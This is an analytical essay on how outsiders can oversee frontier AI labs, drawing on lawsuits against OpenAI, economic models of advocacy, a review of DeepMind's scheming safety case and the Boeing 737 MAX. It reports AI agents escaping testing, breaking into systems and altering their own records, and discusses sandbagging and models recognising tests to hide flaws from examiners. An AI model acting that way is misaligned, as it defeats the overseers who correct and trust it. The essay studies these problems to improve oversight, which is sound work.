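The expertise an auditor needs depends on what it has to check. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate key findings, and METR and Redwood to assess how the models had behaved. A large accounting firm would know how to test whether staff had followed a written safety policy, but probably not whether the policy would stop a model trying to evade it. METR's researchers could judge that better, but have less experience checking thousands of routine records every year.

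A good audit would probably need a team from more than one of these fields, and few people understand frontier models. Many of them work for the labs or used to, and labs may now compete to hire the rest as auditors. An auditor may not need to know as much as the developer, but someone on the team has to recognise when a reassuring answer from the lab is incomplete.

#### Who chooses and pays?

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, so it will normally choose and pay the firm. Public companies pay their financial auditors too, and the arrangement has failed badly at times. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring independent directors to choose a listed company's auditor, limiting the other services auditors can sell to their clients, and creating a board to inspect auditing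 firms.

AI regulators could copy all three rules. They could also collect a fee from every lab and assign the auditors themselves, so that a firm wouldn't lose work by criticising a client. Refusing the lab's money, as METR does, removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves the examiner dependent on donors, who may have interests of their own. The examiner also still depends on the lab if they need its permission to come back.

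### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can demand records without being invited. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September 2026 and sued it on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, METR, an invited nonprofit, got far better evidence than a state with subpoena power. OpenAI had reasons to treat them differently, since METR had agreed to limits on what it could examine and publish, while Bonta was looking for violations of the law. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The state also allowed less than seven weeks between the subpoena and the lawsuit, a short time for a dispute over confidential records.

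The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers serious interference with rights the public shares. The two claims require different evidence.

The deception claims need relatively little technical proof. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure conditions under constant oversight. He can compare those assurances with OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. According to Xinhua, he also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The lawyers will need someone to explain what counts as losing control, because an agent that opens a forbidden web page is very different from one that breaks into a health database. But much of the argument concerns what the company knew and what it said, and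 lawyers can compare the two much as Legal Aid of Arkansas compared a public notice with a rule.

To prove a nuisance, the state has to show that OpenAI's testing substantially and unreasonably interfered with the public's rights. Its experts would have to explain how the agents escaped, which precautions were available at the time, and whether those would have worked. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major lab has found. That claim could support a defence that nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably. The state might answer that a company in that position shouldn't have removed the safeguards and run tens of thousands of agents.

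The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and there are two, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be trivial for OpenAI:

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000$$

California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation. If there were a million such violations, the maximum penalty would be $5 billion. The order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than either sum, but the judge would need independent technical help to write it and to check that the company complied. In the Idaho benefits case, a court appointed a special master for this kind of work 12 years after the suit began.

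### The suit against five developers

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and using AI to build better AI. When the suit was announced, no judge had ruled on it and no company had filed a response.

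The nonprofits have a harder case to prove than California, which can base much of its suit on a break-in that happened. The nonprofits point to past attacks too, but to justify a freeze they have to persuade a judge that future models are too dangerous to build at any of five companies, which have different models and safeguards. No test of a current model can settle that. Experts disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe, and the companies can afford to hire many of them.

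The nonprofits' best evidence may be statements they can get for free. Their complaint quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger of the technology, and a court can generally admit a company's statements as evidence against it. Admissions by state employees were also important evidence in the Idaho case, but those employees were describing errors in a formula already in use. An executive who says that AI might one day destroy humanity hasn't admitted that his company's next model will, and he can say he gave the warning because he takes safety seriously.

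The nonprofits also face a legal restriction that the attorney general doesn't. Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. An organisation may be able to meet this test by showing that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the problem. California's Supreme Court accepted that argument in a case brought by a doctors' association in 2023.

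If the suit survives these early objections, the nonprofits could demand internal records through discovery. They would then need people who can understand the records, and probably a lot of AI to help analyze them. METR's investigators used $400,000 worth of AI to study about a week of activity at one lab, and OpenAI paid for that AI use.

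## Must an overseer know as much as the developer it checks?

The nonprofits suing five AI developers will never know as much about the companies' models as the companies do, and neither will METR or the British government. Someone who thinks this makes outside oversight hopeless could argue as follows:

1. The developer knows more about its system than any outsider can.
2. Nobody can find a system's faults without knowing about as much as the people who built it.
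3. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what the developer tells them.
4. The developer wants approval, so it won't tell them anything that counts against the system.

If all four claims hold, an overseer has to match the developer's expertise or give up. The claim that the developer knows more is usually true, but Idaho's officials couldn't explain their own benefit formula, and OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that its agents had broken in. People outside an organisation sometimes see what a system does before its builders do. The other three claims are much weaker.

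### What a weak examiner can find

Suppose a system has 50 serious flaws, and an examiner has only a 5% chance of catching each one. If the catches are independent, her chance of finding at least one is:

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

With only two flaws, it is about 10%. The table compares her with two stronger examiners.

| What the examiner finds | Catches 5% of flaws | Catches 50% | Catches 90% |
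|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 50 | 92% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| At least one of two | 10% | 75% | 99% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 25% | 81% |
| All 50 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0.5% |

A weak examiner can discredit a flawed system but can't certify that a system is sound. Suppose a regulator thinks a system is equally likely to have no flaws or two. The probability that a weak examiner finds nothing is 1 if there are no flaws and about 0.9 if there are two. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so finding nothing should raise the regulator's confidence that the system is sound from 50% to about 53%. Hiring more examiners helps slowly, since it would take 58 working independently to have a 90% chance of catching both flaws between them.

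Matching the developer's expertise wouldn't solve this problem either. Even an examiner who catches 90% of flaws would miss five out of 50 on average and have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding them all.

The example favors the weak examiner by treating all flaws as equally hard to find. Real flaws differ in difficulty, and someone who catches 5% of them may catch the easy ones every time but never find the subtle ones. But the flaws that remain in a finished system are ones the developer missed, so an outsider with different training may have a better chance of spotting them than another engineer from the same company.

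### Learning from interested parties

An overseer doesn't have to find all the evidence herself. Courts have long relied on evidence from people who want a particular result, and economists have studied when this works.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) considers parties who have the facts and can hide them but can't falsify them. Suppose a lab has run a safety test scored from 0 to 100. A lab that scored 95 will publish the result, so silence suggests a lower score. A lab that scored 80 will then publish too, so that nobody mistakes it for one that scored 20. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, until only a lab that scored 0 has no reason to publish. A sceptical regulator can therefore learn the result without an opposing expert, provided she knows that the lab ran the test and wants approval.

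Less sceptical decision-makers, who learn only what somebody tells them, need parties whose interests conflict enough. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica later restated this condition: whatever the truth is, at least one party must want the decision-maker to know it. A judge who understands nothing about DNA software could then reach the right answer, because one side would always show her the fact that mattered.

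This is encouraging for judges but less so for challengers, because the result depends on the challenger having the facts. A defender who has never seen the laboratory's files can't reveal what is in them. The model therefore supports disclosure more strongly than it supports teaching judges statistics. It also assumes that nobody falsifies evidence, which is doubtful for AI agents, since some of OpenAI's agents altered their own records.

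An experiment suggests that competition between experts can help non-experts even when the experts are free to lie. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, paid participants 50 cents for each multiple-choice maths problem they answered correctly. Before each problem, two "experts" saw the correct answer and told the participants which answer to choose. One expert gained if participants answered correctly and the other had conflicting interests, but participants didn't know which was which. Participants who heard the experts did better than people who worked alone, mainly because they trusted the experts when both gave the same answer. They did better still when experts faced a penalty for lying or a risk of being checked, and small penalties could work as well as large ones. But both experts had seen the answer, so the experiment can't show what happens when one side has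 to argue without the facts.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) drops the assumption that the parties start with the facts. In its model, nobody knows the facts until someone makes the effort to investigate, and the decision-maker can reward investigators only based on the resulting decision.

A regulator could ask one auditor to look for reasons both to tighten and to loosen the rules on a model. If she finds only a reason to tighten them, the regulator will tighten them. If she also finds an equally good reason to loosen them, the two cancel out and the rules stay as they are. An auditor who earns a bonus when the rules change will stop after her first discovery, because a second could cancel it. One who earns a bonus when the rules stay the same needn't look at all. The solution is to hire two advocates, one for each side, and reward each for winning.

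Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, set out the rewards in a version of this model. An advocate wins if she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, so searching is worth the cost only if she stands to gain at least:

$$\frac{\text{cost of searching}}{P(\text{she finds evidence}) \times P(\text{her opponent finds none})}$$

The economists gave both sides the same costs and chances. The sums look very different if the sides are unequal. Suppose a deployer can search its own records for $10,000 with a 50% chance of finding helpful evidence, while a challenger without those records would have to spend $100,000 for a 10% chance:

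$$\text{deployer: } \frac{\$10{,}000}{0.5 \times 0.9} \approx \$22{,}000 \qquad \text{challenger: } \frac{\$100{,}000}{0.1 \times 0.5} = \$2{,}000{,}000$$

If the challenger had the same access, she would have the same cost and chance of success, and her figure would fall to $40,000. A defendant who faces years in prison may well have $2 million at stake, but that isn't money he can use to pay a statistician.

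In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey predict that when evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less and its opponent gathers more. Volunteers in a laboratory behaved much as predicted. So opposition can make up for an overseer's lack of knowledge, but only if the opposing party can afford to gather evidence.

### Making the developer prove safety

An overseer can also refuse permission until the developer shows that its system is safe. The developer then has to find the evidence, and missing evidence counts against it, as it would under the proposed Rule 707. Even an overseer that knows fairly little can learn something this way because, as Sanchirico points out in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, some evidence is easier to produce for those who behaved well. A lab that logged every test can hand over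 the logs, but one that didn't would have to fake them convincingly.

In several industries, the developer's proof is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have adopted safety cases.

Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. It addressed *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

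*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people who each worked about one day a week for three months and had little contact with the company. Some had never worked on a safety case before.

They used two well-known accidents to argue against the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a bad software release at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks let the change through without anyone having to hide it.

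The examples are good but not decisive. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, and a saboteur might behave in ways that attract more suspicion. Still, a saboteur could try to make a harmful change look like an honest mistake. The reviewers didn't need special knowledge of Gemini to see this, or to see that DeepMind had offered little evidence that supervision would stop it.

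The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", described how staff supervised the model, or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The company also did not prove that Gemini wasn't *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests. They judged that the test results only weakly supported the claim that Gemini lacked dangerous abilities in real use.

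This is what we would expect from the example with 50 flaws. A small team discredited an argument but couldn't say whether the model was dangerous. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or written it only as research. If it was research, some of the gaps matter less.

Judging a safety case still takes skill. The team included people who knew machine learning, AI testing and how other industries prove safety. A reviewer without that knowledge could have checked that every claim had a citation, but might not have noticed that the sources cited for situational awareness supported a weaker claim than DeepMind's. A reviewer needs enough expertise to ask what would make the argument false and to recognise when the answer is missing, but less than she would need to train the model.

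The work gets harder as models improve. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) predicts that developers of the most capable systems will probably no longer be able to argue that their models are too weak to do harm, given the stealth that OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face attack. A developer could argue instead that its model is aligned and so won't cause harm in any setting, but according to the paper, no known safety case shows this. Or it could argue that outside controls will contain the model, but this is also difficult to prove. A company that buys the model doesn't get the developer's controls with it, so each customer may have to make that argument again.

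Beniers and colleagues offer some support for having the developer argue first. They found that when one side searches first and the other responds, the decision-maker can pay the two sides less, because she can adjust the second side's reward to what the first has found. The drawback is a slower decision or less investigation.

### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have worked for decades with less expertise than manufacturers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft to Boeing employees. According to The Columbian, the FAA office overseeing this work had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, while Boeing had 1,500 people doing it.

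The system had nevertheless coincided with a very good safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports a worldwide five-year average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. The regulator can't take all the credit, since manufacturers and airlines lose money and customers when planes crash. But the record is hard to reconcile with the claim that oversight always fails when the overseer has less expertise than the developer.

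Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new flight software called MCAS, which was supposed to make the plane handle like earlier 737s. In each crash, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS for one high-speed manoeuvre, then changed it to work at low speeds too and made it much more forceful.

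A shortage of skilled staff was part of the problem. The international review panel found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the new design, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet* (2019). The FAA also lacked information. Boeing's technical description did not fully explain when MCAS activated or how far it could push the nose down, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

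More engineers at the FAA might have asked better questions, but an engineer who receives an incomplete description can still approve a dangerous design. Some of the most important evidence was easy to understand. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and concluded that the result could be catastrophic, according to a congressional report described by Fortune (2020). An official who was shown this evidence wouldn't need to know how to design an aircraft to see why it mattered.

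Boeing employees could have filled some of the gaps. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that the company had ignored warnings from specialist engineers during certification. An overseer can get this kind of knowledge with little effort if employees can safely report to it directly.

The panel said delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved, Quartz reported. By 2016, however, the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. An overseer can let the developer do most of the work, but it has to keep enough people and authority to check the riskiest parts itself.

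The panel had 28 members plus a chairman, met for four weeks in total and spent two weeks examining Boeing's certification records. It still identified weaknesses that years of certification had missed. This suggests that outsiders can learn a lot in a short time, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the panel already knew from two crashes where to look.

Making Boeing prove compliance wasn't enough either. The watchdog found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. That process allowed some parts of the MAX to meet older standards, in some cases from 1967, and did not require them to reassess how every change affected the whole aircraft. The panel pointed out that a plane can comply with every rule and still be unsafe if the rules don't cover what goes wrong. The auditors that AI labs are now hiring will face the same problem if they check only whether a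 lab met its own standards.

### Where the comparison with courts holds

Oversight of frontier labs raises the same problems of access, notice and burden of proof as the courtroom disputes over software. Boeing's incomplete description of MCAS shows that a regulator can lack access too. Without notice that a test result exists, even a sceptical regulator can't treat a developer's silence about it as a warning. If nobody knows whether a model is safe, the outcome depends on which side bears the burden of proof.

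An AI regulator could also check whether a lab ran the tests it promised, which takes little technical skill. The legal aid lawyers who won cases over skipped procedures used the same tactic.

### Where it breaks down

Frontier models change faster than forensic software. A laboratory can validate a DNA program and use that version for years, which gives defence experts time to study it. Barrett and colleagues' review, published in April 2026, relied on a Gemini 2.5 Pro model card dated ten months earlier. According to the card, if a model stays below a certain warning level, Google will assume that models it develops before the next scheduled test are also safe in that respect. But the reviewers point out that Google is working to improve some of the abilities that would undermine the safety case, because they also make a model more useful. They recommend that a safety case describe what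 behaviour would make it invalid.

A DNA program also can't tell a validation sample from a real one, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. This undermines the assumption that an examiner has an independent chance of catching each flaw, because the model could hide all of them at once. If it recognises the test 80% of the time and then hides everything, the weak examiner's 92% chance of finding at least one of 50 flaws falls to:

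$$0.2 \times 0.92 \approx 0.18$$

Repeating the test may not help if the model recognises it every time. The examiner would do better to study the model's ordinary work, which requires access to the lab's internal records.

Courts usually act after someone has been hurt or charged with a crime. That delay is tolerable when a judge can restore a person's benefits or overturn a conviction, but courts are a poor way to deal with a system that could do widespread damage before anyone files a claim. The FAA, by contrast, must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. Even approval at release could come too late for an AI model, which can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as an OpenAI model did.

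A criminal defendant also has a lawyer whose job is to attack the prosecution's evidence. Before a lab deploys a model, usually nobody has the job of arguing against deployment. Barrett and colleagues chose to argue that side, and began by trying to show that Gemini was unsafe to deploy. A regulator could pay a team to do this for every major model, with access to the lab's records and a budget that doesn't depend on the lab's goodwill. Following Dewatripont and Tirole, it could reward the team when its objections change the decision. The regulator would still need people who can tell a serious objection from a weak one, because paying the team this way gives it a reason to exaggerate.
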